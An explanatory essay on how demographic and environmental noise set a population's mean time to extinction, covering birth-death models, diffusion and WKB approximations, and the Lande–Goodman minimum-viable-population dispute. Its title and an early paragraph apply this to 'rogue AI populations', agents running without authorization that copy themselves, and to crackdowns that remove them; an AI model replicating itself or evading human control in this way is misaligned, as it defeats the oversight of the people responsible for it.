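# How chance deaths and environmental shocks set a population's time to extinction, and what this implies for rogue AI populations

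## Two kinds of chance and the time to extinction

A population's time to extinction is how long it takes for its last member to die. Conservationists try to lengthen it for endangered species, and people who fight pests and infectious diseases try to shorten it. Any population with a limit on its size dies out sooner or later, so biologists ask how long this takes on average, and how that time depends on the population's size and the kind of chance events it faces.

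When individuals die and reproduce independently of one another in a steady environment, the mean time to extinction grows exponentially with the carrying capacity, which is the number of individuals the environment can support. When good and bad periods affect the whole population at once, the mean time usually grows only as a power of the carrying capacity.

Rogue AI populations are made up of AI agents that run without authorization or human control and can set up more agents like themselves. Crackdowns that remove many of these agents at about the same time might make small populations far more fragile than the model in Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, suggests, because that model has steady losses.

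### Births, deaths and the number zero

A simple population model starts from two rates. The birth rate is the average number of offspring an individual produces per unit of time, and the death rate is its chance of dying per unit of time. The growth rate, r, is the birth rate minus the death rate, measured while the population is small and has food and space to spare. In an example from Melbourne's encyclopedia entry *Demographic stochasticity*, identical individuals reproduce at a rate of 0.2 and die at a rate of 0.1, so r is 0.1 and the population grows on average by about 10% per unit of time.

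Growth slows as the population fills its environment. Births fall, deaths rise, or both, until the two balance at the carrying capacity, K. The usual way to write this is the logistic equation, in which N is the number of individuals:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows at nearly its full rate. Growth stops at N = K, where the bracket is zero. *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande, 1993) used a simpler rule, with growth at the full rate up to K and none beyond it. Its conclusions broadly agree with earlier results for logistic growth, so the exact shape of the slowdown matters little here.

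Real populations consist of whole individuals that die or reproduce at unpredictable moments, so N moves up and down in random steps. The logistic equation leaves this out. It treats N as a smooth quantity and predicts that a population with a positive r settles at K and stays there forever. Without immigration, a population that reaches zero stays there, so mathematicians call zero an absorbing state. Because K keeps the population from growing indefinitely, deaths must eventually outnumber births for long enough to bring it to zero, and extinction is certain.

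That argument depends on the ceiling. Melbourne's example has no ceiling, and he simulated it 1,000 times with four founders each. The smooth equation predicts about 1,600 individuals after 60 units of time, but 62 of the 1,000 populations had died out by then. In theory, nearly the same share would eventually die out given unlimited time, because each founder's descendants die out with probability 0.1/0.2 (the death rate over the birth rate), or one half, so all four lines fail in one case out of 16. Most of the surviving populations had already grown too large for chance deaths to threaten them. A carrying capacity of, say, 35 would have kept them small enough to remain at risk.

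### Independent and shared misfortune

Demographic stochasticity, or demographic noise, is chance variation in births and deaths that affects each individual independently. Environmental stochasticity, or environmental noise, is random change over time in the birth or death rates of all individuals at once. Yahalom, Steinmetz and Shnerb (2019), in *A comprehensive phase diagram for logistic populations in fluctuating environment*, give an animal's accidental encounter with a predator or a piece of food as an example of demographic noise, and a drought or cold wave as an example of environmental noise.

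The study of demographic noise began with surnames. Victorians worried that England's aristocratic families were dying out, and some blamed the comforts of upper-class life. Francis Galton proposed that chance might be enough to explain it, because some fathers happen to have no sons. He and the mathematician Henry Watson offered a solution in 1874, which Johan Steffensen corrected in 1930. In 1931, Alfred Lotka applied Steffensen's result to American census data. According to Melbourne, Lotka found a probability of 0.88 that a male line would end.

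A family line begins with one man, but in a large population chance births and deaths mostly cancel out. Suppose that in every generation a separate coin toss decides whether each individual leaves two offspring or dies without any. A population of 100 then has 100 members in the next generation on average, with a typical deviation of 10, or 10% of the population. For a population of 10,000, the typical deviation is 100, or 1%. The variances of independent events add up, so the variance of the total is proportional to the population size N, and the typical deviation is proportional to the square root of N.

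Now suppose a single toss decides whether the whole population has a good year and grows by 10%, or a bad year and shrinks by 10%. The population of 100 gains or loses 10 individuals, and the population of 10,000 gains or loses 1,000. The deviation is proportional to N, so it remains 10% at every size.

Lande expressed the same contrast through the growth rate, r. Demographic noise gives r a variance of V₁/N from one unit of time to the next, where N is the population size and V₁ measures how much individuals differ in their luck. Environmental noise gives r a variance of Vₑ, whatever the population size. In the coin example V₁ is 1 and Vₑ is 0.01, so the two noises are equally strong at 100 individuals and environmental noise dominates in any larger population. According to Melbourne, field studies also often find the changeover at around 100 individuals, though the figure ranges over several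 orders of magnitude between populations.

Several large field studies that Yahalom and colleagues cite found that fluctuations in natural populations are roughly proportional to population size, N. Shocks that hit all members together are therefore normal for large wild populations. Demographic noise still matters in them, because bad years can reduce a large population to a handful, and individual accidents then determine whether it recovers.

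The two kinds of chance differ most in how likely they are to kill everyone at once. With separate tosses, 100 individuals all toss tails in the same generation about once in 10³⁰ generations. For 10,000 individuals, it happens about once in 10³⁰¹⁰. If one toss decided the fate of the whole population, the chance would be one half at either size.

Biologists often treat catastrophes, or shocks, as a separate category of sudden events that remove a large share of the population. *Stochastic extinction*, an explainer in conservation biology, argues instead that a catastrophe is only the extreme end of ordinary environmental variation, since the longer a census runs, the larger the extremes it records, and no natural line separates catastrophes from other bad events. This is a fair description of nature, but modelers keep the distinction because the mathematics of many small changes fails when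 a single event removes half the population.

### Two meanings of "correlated"

In writing on extinction, "correlated" has two meanings. Correlation across individuals means that many individuals fare well or badly at the same moment, which makes the noise environmental. Correlation across time means that bad years tend to follow bad years, and the correlation time measures how long a run of them typically lasts.

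Whether a shock is shared across a population is separate from whether it persists over time. If each year's weather is independent of earlier years, a drought affects the whole population but doesn't make a drought the next year any more likely. Physicists call noise that is uncorrelated over time white, and noise that is correlated over time coloured. Conversely, a plant rooted in poor soil may do badly season after season while its neighbours thrive. The effect persists, but it is confined to that plant and averages out in a large stand.

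Real disturbances also fall between the two extremes. A storm may kill the birds on one side of an island and spare the rest. Yahalom and colleagues acknowledge that natural events affect groups of many different sizes, and that theorists model only the two extremes for simplicity.

### The mean time to extinction

The mean time to extinction, T, is the average time that a population starting at its carrying capacity, K, takes to die out. The starting size makes little difference once a population has established itself. If the population tends to grow when it is small, it soon reaches a size near K and stays near it for almost all of its remaining existence.

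Times to extinction vary widely around their average. Kessler and Shnerb (2023), in *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes*, explain why. The final decline from K to zero is quick compared with the wait before it begins. Many earlier declines fail, and the population grows back to K each time, so each stretch of time is a new trial with the same small probability of extinction. Similarly, a radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has lasted.

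Waiting times of this kind follow an exponential distribution. The chance that the population has died out by time t is

1 − exp(−t/T)

and T is the only number needed to work it out. Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), in *Stochastic models of population extinction*, a review of the field, report that this form holds in almost any population model, including very complex ones, provided that the population starts large enough to escape an early death.

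Melbourne worked through a case with simulated animals. Births, deaths and the sex of each newborn were matters of chance, and the population started near its carrying capacity of 35. He ran the model 5,000 times for 1,000 generations, and from the rate at which populations disappeared he estimated T at 7,719 generations. The formula then gives these risks:

- within 100 generations, 1 − exp(−100/7,719), or about 1.3%
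- within 1,000 generations, about 12%
- within 7,719 generations, about 63%

Half of such populations go extinct within about 5,350 generations, well before the mean, while one in 20 lasts more than three times as long as the mean. Melbourne checked the estimate by simulating about 67,000 populations until each went extinct. They lasted 7,705 generations on average, with a standard error of 30.

So a long T does not guarantee a long initial safe period. Out of 100 populations like Melbourne's, about one would go extinct in the first 100 generations. The formula also fails for small groups of founders, whose risk is high at first and drops if they survive the early period. Ovaskainen and Meerson warn that the mean time to extinction can be very misleading for such groups. The four founders in the earlier example had about a 6% chance of dying out early, which an average over the long-lived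 survivors would not show.

### What happens when the carrying capacity doubles

Under exponential scaling, T grows like e to the power bK, where b is a positive constant that depends on the species and its surroundings, so adding a fixed amount to K always multiplies T by the same factor. Under power-law, or polynomial, scaling, T grows like K to the power c, where c is another positive constant, so doubling K always multiplies T by the same factor.

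The table shows both laws with time in years and illustrative constants b = 0.1 and c = 2. It omits the factors that multiply each expression in the full formula, which matter less as K increases.

| Carrying capacity, K | T under exponential scaling (years) | T under power-law scaling (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 148 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 485 million | 40,000 |
| 400 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 160,000 |

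In the exponential column, adding seven individuals is enough to double T, whatever the population's size. Doubling K from 50 to 100 multiplies T by 148, and doubling it again multiplies T by 22,000. At 400 individuals, the mean time to extinction is more than ten million times the age of the universe. In the power-law column, every doubling of K, for instance by doubling the population's habitat, multiplies T by four.

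At K = 50, unlike in the other rows, the power law gives the longer time. Lande showed that, whatever the constants, T under demographic noise alone exceeds T under environmental noise alone once K is large enough, but the constants determine whether that takes a small population or a large one. With the constants used here, the curves cross near K = 90. The comparison does not imply that shared bad years could help a small population, because a real population has to survive individual accidents as well.

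Both laws assume a positive long-run growth rate, which is the average growth of the logarithm of population size below K, after subtracting the effects of fluctuations and shocks. If that rate is negative, the population shrinks, and T grows only with the logarithm of its initial size. At a steady decline of 0.1 per year, a population of 100 lasts about 46 years and one of 10,000 lasts about 92.

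Under the power law, how much a larger K protects a population depends on c. Doubling K lengthens T by only 41% when c = 0.5, but multiplies it by 32 when c = 5. The value of c is high when the population grows fast relative to the swings in its environment. Lande concluded that a population of modest size can then persist for a very long time, even though bad years affect all its members at once.

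## A population in a steady environment

In a constant environment, a population can die out only through chance in individual births and deaths. Deaths must outnumber births until no individuals are left, even though births are more likely than deaths whenever the population is below its carrying capacity, K. For the simplest models, calculating the time to extinction requires little more than algebra.

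### Stepping down to zero

Suppose a habitat has M places, each with room for one individual. Individuals die at random, and time is measured in average lifetimes. Each individual produces an average of R₀ offspring in its lifetime, and every newborn lands on a random place and survives only if that place is free. Ecologists call this the stochastic logistic model. Epidemiologists call it the susceptible-infected-susceptible model, because it also describes an infection that people can catch again as soon as they recover. In that case, the places are people and the individuals are cases of the disease.

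When there are N individuals, deaths occur at a total rate D = N and successful births at B = R₀N(1 − N/M). The two rates are equal when N is at the carrying capacity, K = M(1 − 1/R₀). If R₀ = 2, K is half the number of places, and the ratio B/D is 2 − N/K. Births are then about twice as frequent as deaths in a tiny population, 1.5 times as frequent at half the carrying capacity, and equally frequent at K.

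We can find the mean time to extinction, T, by splitting the decline into single steps. Let t(N) be the average time that a population of N individuals takes to fall to N − 1 for the first time. A population that starts at K has to pass through every smaller size on its way to zero, so T is the sum of t(K), t(K − 1) and so on down to t(1).

At size N, the next event comes after 1/(B + D) units of time on average. With probability D/(B + D) it is a death, which completes the step. With probability B/(B + D) it is a birth. The population then has to fall back from N + 1 to N, which takes t(N + 1), and after that it still has the original step ahead of it, which takes t(N). Adding up these times and solving for t(N) gives

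t(N) = 1/D + (B/D) × t(N + 1)

where B and D are the rates at size N. No birth succeeds when every place is full, so t(M) is simply 1/M, and each smaller size follows from the one above it. Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, derive an exact formula for T in this way. With R₀ = 2 and K = 20, the steps take the following times on average:

| Stage of the decline | Average time (lifetimes) |
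|---|---|
| From 20 individuals to 10 | 13 |
| From 10 to 5 | 101 |
| From 5 to 1 | 967 |
| From 1 to 0 | 960 |
| Total, T | about 2,040 |

The population falls to half its size fairly often, and almost all of the time to extinction comes after that. Going from one individual to none takes 960 lifetimes on average, because nearly half the time the lone individual's descendants fill the habitat again. The population then stays near 20 until another decline brings it back down to one.

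### Why the time grows exponentially

Substituting the equation for each size into the equation for the size below multiplies the ratios B/D together. The largest product runs over all sizes from one up to the carrying capacity, because the ratio falls below 1 beyond that point and further factors make the product smaller. For K = 20 the product is

1.95 × 1.90 × 1.85 × … × 1.05 ≈ 1,600

For K = 50, the product has 49 factors, which fall from 1.98 to 1.02, and it is about 170 million. In both cases, T is of the same order of magnitude as the product.

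The factors run from just under 2 down to just over 1 whether K is 20 or 50, so their geometric mean is nearly the same, about 1.47. A larger K only adds more factors. The logarithm of their product is the sum of ln(B/D) over all sizes up to K, and ln(2 − N/K) averages 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.386, over that range. The product therefore grows like e^(0.386K), which is exponential scaling with b = 0.386. Each individual added to the carrying capacity multiplies T by about 1.47.

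The same rule covers any model of this type in which the population changes by one individual at a time. *Extinction of metastable stochastic populations* (Assaf and Meerson, 2009) shows that the exponent is the area under ln(B/D) between zero and the carrying capacity. If births far exceed deaths when the population is small, this area is large and the expected time to extinction is long.

T can also be worked out from the chance that a single decline is fatal. Each time the population in the example drops from 20 individuals to 19, it has about one chance in 3,400 of reaching zero before it returns to 20. Such drops happen 1.7 times per lifetime on average, so T is again about 2,000 lifetimes. With K = 50, the corresponding chance for a drop from 50 to 49 is about one in 350 million. To die out, the larger population has to fall through 30 more sizes, and at nearly all of them a birth is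 more likely than a death.

Nearly all extinctions happen through declines that include some births. Any one such sequence of births and deaths is less likely than an unbroken run of deaths, but there are very many of them. The chance that the next 20 events in the smaller population are all deaths is only about one in 65 million.

### The formula for large populations

When the population is large, the exact sum simplifies. Ovaskainen and Meerson give this result for the stochastic logistic model, with time measured in average lifetimes:

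T ≈ [R₀/(R₀ − 1)²] × √(2π/M) × exp[(ln R₀ − 1 + 1/R₀) × M]

For R₀ = 2, the number of places M is 2K, and the formula reduces to 2 × √(π/K) × exp(0.386K). It gives:

- about 1,800 lifetimes for K = 20, which is 12% below the exact figure
- about 120 million lifetimes for K = 50
- about 2 × 10¹⁶ lifetimes for K = 100

For insects that live a month, these times are 150 years, ten million years and more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. When K rises from 20 to 50, the square root reduces the extinction time by only 37%, while the exponential increases it about 108,000-fold.

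The result also depends heavily on R₀. If individuals produce 1.1 offspring per lifetime instead of 2, b drops from 0.386 to 0.048, and a population with K = 100 lasts only about 1,000 lifetimes. Raising K by about 14 then doubles the exponential factor, compared with about two when R₀ = 2. A carrying capacity of 100 is therefore ample for a species with R₀ = 2 but inadequate for one with R₀ = 1.1, even in a steady environment.

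Lande traces the exponential law to Robert MacArthur and Edward Wilson in 1967, to Richter-Dyn and Goel's *On the extinction of a colonizing species* (1972) and to Egbert Leigh in 1981. Leigh's exponent was rK/V₁, where r is the growth rate and V₁ is the variation in individual luck. Lande's exponent is twice as large because his population grows at the full rate until it reaches the ceiling, while Leigh's grows logistically, so its per-capita growth rate averages half of r between zero and K. *Extinction drives emergent metastability in complex ecosystems* (2026) treats extinction times as exponentially long in model communities of many species.

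### Growing, level and shrinking populations

Lande used the diffusion approximation, a method that treats population size as a continuous quantity making many small random moves. It needs only the average change per unit of time, which is rN, and the variance of that change, which is V₁N. Counting a population as extinct when it falls to one individual, Lande obtained

T = (1/r) × ∫ [e^(a(x − 1))/x] dx − (ln K)/r

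where the integral runs from x = 1 to x = K, and a = 2r/V₁. The formula covers populations that tend to grow and populations that tend to shrink. The table gives its results for V₁ = 1, the value in Lande's own illustration:

| Carrying capacity, K | T when r = 0.1 | T when r = 0 | T when r = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 137 | 32 | 15 |
| 50 | 20,400 | 90 | 24 |
| 100 | 210 million | 189 | 31 |

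When r is positive and K is large, T is nearly proportional to e^(aK)/K. This is the exponential law again, except that dividing by K slightly slows the increase.

When r is zero, the formula becomes T = 2(K − 1 − ln K)/V₁, so doubling a large K roughly doubles T. Births and deaths balance on average at every size, so the population changes only by chance and has no tendency to recover from losses. In one unit of time it typically gains or loses √(V₁N) individuals. Because these random gains and losses partly cancel out, losing all N takes on the order of N/V₁ units of time.

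When r is negative, T grows only with the logarithm of K, as in any steady decline. In the table, increasing K from 50 individuals to 100 adds about seven units to T.

The result for r = 0 depends on the absence of crowding below Lande's ceiling. In the stochastic logistic model, crowding reduces successful births at every population size, so when R₀ = 1 the death rate always exceeds the birth rate. Ovaskainen and Meerson report that T then grows with the square root of the number of places. By their formula, a population that starts with its habitat full lasts about 24 lifetimes if there are 100 places and about 206 if there are 10,000.

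So the mean time to extinction grows exponentially with population size only if something pushes the population back up after a loss. Yu and Li (2017), in *Applications of WKB and Fokker-Planck methods in analyzing population extinction*, describe the same effect in models of two interacting species with only demographic noise. If the two populations tend to return to a fixed balance after a disturbance, the mean time to extinction grows exponentially with population size. If a range of balances can persist and none is favoured, chance can gradually carry the system to the loss of a species, and the time grows only as a power of the initial population size.

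### Where the diffusion approximation fails

The diffusion approximation describes everyday fluctuations well because many births and deaths add up to a bell curve around K, which is fully described by its average and variance. In the model with R₀ = 2 and K = 50, the population has a standard deviation of about seven, so it usually has between 36 and 64 members.

Extinction is about seven standard deviations below K. The population reaches it only through far more deaths and far fewer births than usual, and the probability of that depends on more than the average and the variance. Ovaskainen and Meerson describe the method as an extrapolation from typical fluctuations to large ones. They note that field biologists do much the same when they judge a species' extinction risk from the size of its ordinary fluctuations.

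In the exact calculation, each population size contributes ln(B/D) to the exponent, while the diffusion approximation uses 2(B − D)/(B + D). The two terms are nearly equal when births exceed deaths by 10% (0.0953 and 0.0952), but they differ more when births are twice as frequent as deaths (0.693 and 0.667). The error at any one size is small, but it adds up over all the sizes between K and zero, and T depends exponentially on the sum of the terms.

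For R₀ = 2, the exact exponent is 0.1931M and the diffusion exponent is 0.1891M. At M = 1,000 (K = 500), the exponentials differ by a factor of 59. With the terms in front of the exponentials included, the diffusion estimate of T is too short by a factor of about 56. For R₀ = 3 and the same M, it is too short by a factor of about seven billion, calculated from the formulas of Doering and colleagues.

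Doering and colleagues found that the continuous approximation is harder to justify for larger populations. It requires that the ratio of births to deaths not exceed 1 by much more than M to the power −1/3, where M is the number of places. This is 10% for 1,000 places but only 1% for a million. Earlier numerical tests seemed to confirm the diffusion result for a logistic model, but according to Doering and colleagues, those tests all used growth rates close to zero. The group also showed that no corrected diffusion equation can give both the right extinction time and the right everyday fluctuations.

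These errors barely affect Lande's conclusions. He stated that his method requires a low growth rate, and even outside that range it correctly predicts that T grows exponentially with K. At R₀ = 2, its exponent is only about 2% too small. For K = 50, it gives about 86 million lifetimes instead of 120 million. For K = 500, it is off by a factor of 56, but the correct T is around 10⁸³ lifetimes, so the difference could not affect any practical decision. The approximation is more of a problem for fast-growing populations and for anyone who needs the actual value of T.

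### The WKB method

The WKB method from physics is a better tool for rare events. It is named after Gregor Wentzel, Hendrik Kramers and Léon Brillouin, who developed it for quantum mechanics and each published on it in 1926. It came into wide use in population biology only in the past few decades.

A long-lived population spends a fixed share of its time at each size. It can disappear only when its last individual dies, so its extinction rate, 1/T, is the death rate of one individual multiplied by the share of time the population has just one member. The method calculates that share, which in the example with K = 20 is about one lifetime in every 2,000.

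Both methods start from the master equation, which tracks the probability of every population size exactly. The diffusion approximation assumes that these probabilities change only slightly from one size to the next. This holds near K. But in a small population with R₀ = 2, the probabilities of neighbouring sizes can differ by a factor of almost two. Their logarithms still change smoothly, so the WKB method writes the probability of N individuals as roughly

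e^(−K × S(N/K))

and solves for the smooth function S. For models with single births and deaths, the solution contains the same sum of ln(B/D) as the exact calculation. The WKB method can also handle many models that have no manageable exact solution, including some with several births at once or several interacting species. It too breaks down when only a few individuals remain, so researchers combine it with a separate calculation for the smallest sizes.

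The method also identifies the most likely path to extinction. In Assaf and Meerson's equations for models where births and deaths happen one at a time, this path is the usual growth curve run in reverse. During the decline, deaths happen at the usual birth rate and births at the usual death rate. With R₀ = 2 and K = 50, the fall from 49 individuals to one takes about eight lifetimes along this path, but about 120 million lifetimes pass before it happens.

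*WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* (Assaf and Meerson, 2016), a review of the method, applies it to births that come in litters, keeping the average number of offspring the same so that larger litters are rarer. For a slow-growing population in which every litter has k young, the exponent shrinks by a factor of (k + 1)/2, because a few large litters average out less well than many small ones. Litters of three therefore halve the exponent, and the population needs about twice the carrying capacity to last as long.

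Large size also protects a population less if it has trouble growing when small, for example because individuals cannot find mates. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. If the effect is strong, deaths outnumber births below a critical size. The population then only has to fall by chance from K to the critical size, after which it tends to shrink to zero without further bad luck. T still grows exponentially with K, but only the sizes between K and the critical size add to the exponent.

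### Small founding groups

A new population usually starts with a few founders, far below its carrying capacity. As in the earlier example with four founders, the lines fail almost independently while there is plenty of free space, so in the stochastic logistic model all n of them die out early with a probability of about 1/R₀ⁿ. Doering and colleagues show that the mean time to extinction for n founders is therefore

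(1 − 1/R₀ⁿ) × T

With R₀ = 2 and K = 50, a population founded by one individual lasts about 61 million lifetimes on average, half as long as one that starts at full size. This average combines two very different outcomes. About half of these populations die out early, after 0.7 of a lifetime on average, while the others grow to about 50 individuals and then last about 120 million lifetimes on average.

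Extra founders and extra carrying capacity (K) protect a population in different ways. With R₀ = 2, a population with five founders dies out early about 3% of the time and one with ten founders about 0.1% of the time, so adding more than ten hardly improves the odds. Increasing K from 50 to 5,000 barely changes this early risk, because a few individuals rarely compete for space in either habitat, but it makes populations that survive the early period last enormously longer.

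Slow-growing populations need many more founders. With R₀ = 1.1, a single founder's line dies out about 91% of the time. With ten founders, the risk of extinction is still about 39%, and it takes about 50 to bring it below 1%. In records of introduced species, larger and more frequent releases are likewise more likely to establish a lasting population.

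## A population whose good and bad years are shared

In a steady environment, a population dies out only after a long series of separate chance deaths, and each extra individual makes that series longer. Bad years that affect every individual at once can wipe out a population of any size, and the run of bad years needs to be only somewhat longer for a larger one.

### Extinction by halves

Suppose a population doubles in a good year and halves in a bad one. Each year has a two-in-three chance of being good, independent of the other years. The population can't exceed its carrying capacity, K, so a good year has no effect when the population is already at K. It counts as extinct when it falls to one individual. Falling from K to one individual takes ten halvings if K is 1,024 and eleven if K is 2,048.

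The step-by-step calculation for a steady environment works here too, with halvings in place of single deaths. A bad year comes every three years on average, so the first halving from K takes three years. Good years are twice as frequent as bad ones, so each lower step takes three years plus twice the time of the step above it. The steps therefore take 3, 9, 21, 45 years and so on, and they add up to a mean time to extinction of

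T = 6K − 6 − 3 log₂K

T is 6,108 years for K = 1,024 and 12,249 years for K = 2,048. Each halving between K and one multiplies T by two, and doubling K adds one more halving. T therefore grows exponentially with the number of halvings, log₂K, which makes it roughly proportional to K. In a steady environment, each individual contributes a factor to T, so a population of 1,024 contributes about a thousand factors, and doubling K doubles that number.

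The exponent depends on how common good years are. If four years in five are good, each halving contributes a factor of four and T grows like K². If good and bad years are equally common, the factor is one, and T is only 110 years for K = 1,024 and 132 years for K = 2,048. If bad years are more common, the population shrinks, and each doubling of K adds only a few years to T.

### The long-run growth rate

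Lande replaced the doublings and halvings with many small changes. In his model, the growth rate fluctuates around an average, r, with a variance of Vₑ per unit of time, and its value at one moment is independent of its value at the next. Shared fluctuations change a population by the same percentage at any size below the ceiling, K, so the typical step on a logarithmic scale is the same at all those sizes. On that scale, the distance from K to the last individual is ln K, which is 4.6 when K is 100 and 9.2 when K is 10,000.

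The average step on this scale is smaller than r. Take a population that grows by 10% in good years and shrinks by 10% in bad years, with both equally likely. Its average growth rate is zero, but one good year and one bad year multiply it by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. It loses 1% every two years, so its logarithm falls by about 0.005 a year. The variance of the growth rate is 0.01, and the loss is half of that. In Lande's model, too, the long-run growth rate is

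r − Vₑ/2

The expected population size does not show this loss. After 1,000 such years without a ceiling, a population of 10,000 still has an expected size of 10,000, but its median size is about 66, because a few extremely lucky runs raise the average. Lande cites Lewontin and Cohen's 1969 explanation that the arithmetic mean of the yearly growth factors determines the expected size, while the smaller geometric mean determines the risk of extinction.

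A population with a positive long-run growth rate has to move against its usual trend to die out. For a random walk of this kind, the chance of ever falling a distance L below its starting point is

exp[−2(r − Vₑ/2)L/Vₑ]

The fall from K to one individual has L = ln K, so the chance is e^(−c ln K), or K^(−c), where

c = 2r/Vₑ − 1

The less likely a fatal fall is, the longer the population waits for one, and T grows like K^c. The constant c is simply twice the long-run growth rate divided by Vₑ. Lande's full formula, for a population that starts at K, is

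T = [2/(Vₑc)] × [(K^c − 1)/c − ln K]

The table shows what it gives for an average growth rate of r = 0.1 and four levels of environmental noise.

| Vₑ | Long-run growth rate | c | T at K = 100 | T at K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 3 | 4.4 million | 4.4 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1,890 | 19,800 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 106 | 239 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 28 | 50 |

When c is positive and K is large, T is close to 2K^c/(Vₑc²). T grows faster than K if r is larger than Vₑ, and more slowly if r lies between Vₑ/2 and Vₑ. When c is zero, the formula becomes T = (ln K)²/Vₑ, because the logarithm of population size has no tendency to rise or fall. When c is negative, T grows with the logarithm of K, as in any declining population. All four populations in the table have the same average growth rate, so only variability explains why their extinction times range from 50 to billions of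 time units.

Ovaskainen and Meerson write the exponent as 2r/Vₑ, without subtracting one. Their convention for environmental noise defines r as the long-run growth rate, so the two versions agree. If r is estimated from census data as the average yearly change in the logarithm of population size, it already includes the loss from fluctuations, and subtracting Vₑ/2 again would make the population look more fragile than it is.

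*Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities* (2026) contains the same calculation for logistic growth. Gradual crowding still acts like a wall near K on the logarithmic scale, so both the power law and the logarithmic law hold here too.

Ovaskainen and Meerson also describe the most likely route to extinction when environmental noise is strong and changes quickly. For a while, conditions are just bad enough that the population shrinks as fast as it usually grows. In Lande's model this decline lasts about ln K divided by the long-run growth rate. With r and Vₑ both at 0.1, that is about 92 time units for K = 100 and 106 for K = 200. A bad run of 106 units is half as likely as one of 92, so doubling K only doubles T.

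### Individual and shared misfortune compared

The next table compares demographic noise with environmental noise. The average growth rate is again 0.1, and the variance from individual luck, V₁, is 1. The environmental variance is either 0.1 or 0.05, so the growth rate typically deviates from its average by 0.32 or 0.22 per unit of time.

| K | Demographic noise alone | Environmental noise alone, Vₑ = 0.1 | Both, Vₑ = 0.1 | Environmental noise alone, Vₑ = 0.05 | Both, Vₑ = 0.05 |
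|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 137 | 320 | 29 | 35,500 | 48 |
| 50 | 20,400 | 902 | 82 | 555,000 | 245 |
| 100 | 210 million | 1,890 | 172 | 4.4 million | 1,070 |

At K = 100 and Vₑ = 0.1, a population that faces only demographic noise lasts about 110,000 times as long as one that faces only environmental noise. But at K = 20, the population with only environmental noise lasts more than twice as long as the other. The two survival times are equal at a K between 27 and 28.

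The reversal comes from what happens when only a few individuals remain. With V₁ = 1 and Vₑ = 0.1, the two kinds of noise are equally strong at ten individuals, and below that number individual accidents are the greater danger. On the logarithmic scale, the range from ten down to one makes up 77% of the distance from 20 down to one, but only half of the distance from 100 down to one. A population with a low ceiling therefore always stays close to the sizes at which individual accidents matter most.

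Halving the environmental variance raises c from 1 to 3 and moves the crossing point to about K = 75. A population capped at 100 individuals and subject only to environmental noise then lasts 4.4 million time units on average before going extinct.

Real populations face both kinds of noise. Lande analyzed each one alone, but his general formula also works with their variances added together. The columns for both noises come from that calculation, and their times are far shorter than for either noise alone, because accidents finish off populations that bad years have reduced to a handful. When r equals Vₑ, the result is especially simple:

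T = 2(K − 1 − ln K)/(V₁ + Vₑ)

With Vₑ = 0.1 and V₁ = 1, individual accidents therefore shorten T by a factor of 11 at every K, although T still grows in proportion to K when K is large. In general, individual accidents don't change the exponent c. A large population facing both kinds of noise lasts about as long as a population smaller by a factor of 1 + V₁/Vₑ that faces only environmental noise. With V₁ = 1, this factor is 11 when Vₑ is 0.1 and 21 when Vₑ is 0.05.

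This calculation qualifies Lande's conclusion that populations of modest size can persist for a very long time. With c = 3 and both kinds of noise, a population with K = 100 lasts only about 1,070 time units, while one with K = 1,000 lasts about 525,000. A positive long-run growth rate can still protect a population well, but here the population needs a thousand individuals rather than a hundred.

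Yahalom and colleagues analyzed logistic growth with both kinds of noise and also found a power-law phase. It lies between a phase in which T grows logarithmically and one in which T grows exponentially. The exponential phase requires a limit on how bad the environment can get, and the bell-shaped noise in Lande's model has no such limit.

### A dispute over minimum viable populations

In the 1980s, conservation biologists wanted to know how small a nature reserve could be without its species dying out. Mark Shaffer tentatively proposed in 1981 that a viable population should have a 99% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. Since extinction times roughly follow an exponential distribution, this requires a mean time to extinction of about 99,500 years.

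Goodman argued in *The Minimum Viable Population Problem* (1984), a report for the US National Marine Fisheries Service, and again in 1987, that environmental noise makes such times very hard to reach. He used a birth-death process, in which the population changes by one individual at a time. He made the birth and death rates per individual rise with population size so that their difference stayed at r and the variance of the growth rate stayed at Vₑ instead of averaging out. He concluded that T could grow no faster than roughly in proportion to the population ceiling, and that only a massive ceiling would give long persistence.

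Goodman's proof assumes that r is less than half of Vₑ. He called this restriction "very mild" and justified it by comparison with ordinary births and deaths. If individuals reproduce at rate b and die at rate d, their growth rate is b − d and the variance V₁ is b + d, so the growth rate is always smaller than the variance. But V₁ measures individual luck, while Vₑ comes from environmental changes such as the weather, and nothing requires Vₑ to exceed r. Even for individual luck, the comparison shows only that r is less than V₁, and the assumption would need r to be less than half of V₁.

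Lande pointed out in 1993 that a population's long-run growth rate is negative when its average growth rate, r, is below Vₑ/2. Goodman had therefore shown that a large ceiling offers little protection to populations that are already declining in the long run. In his numerical results for environmental noise alone, he set Vₑ to 1, so a population needed an r above 0.5 to avoid long-run decline.

One of Goodman's own tests fell outside his restriction. He simulated 1,000 populations with a ceiling of 20, an average growth rate r of 0.05, a Vₑ of 0.0625 and a V₁ of 0.25. With these values, r is larger than Vₑ/2 and Lande's formula gives an exponent of 0.6. The populations lasted 122.6 time units on average, close to the 121.4 he had calculated. This agreement confirms Goodman's method for computing T in particular cases, but it doesn't support his general limit on how fast T can grow.

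The limit influenced other researchers before Lande challenged it. According to Lande, Shaffer's chapter *Minimum viable populations* (1987) combined this limit with a model by Warren Ewens and colleagues in which T grows only logarithmically under catastrophes. Shaffer concluded that catastrophes are the greatest danger to populations, followed by environmental noise and then demographic noise. At least three publications between 1989 and 1992 repeated this ranking.

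Lande found the same flaw in the catastrophe model, which also assumed a negative long-run growth rate. That model had no population ceiling, so extinction was certain only if the population tended to decline. He agreed that demographic noise is the least important danger for large enough populations, but he found no general reason to rank catastrophes above environmental noise. He called the prevailing view too pessimistic for populations with a positive long-run growth rate. He argued that few species would exist today if Goodman's assumption were generally true.

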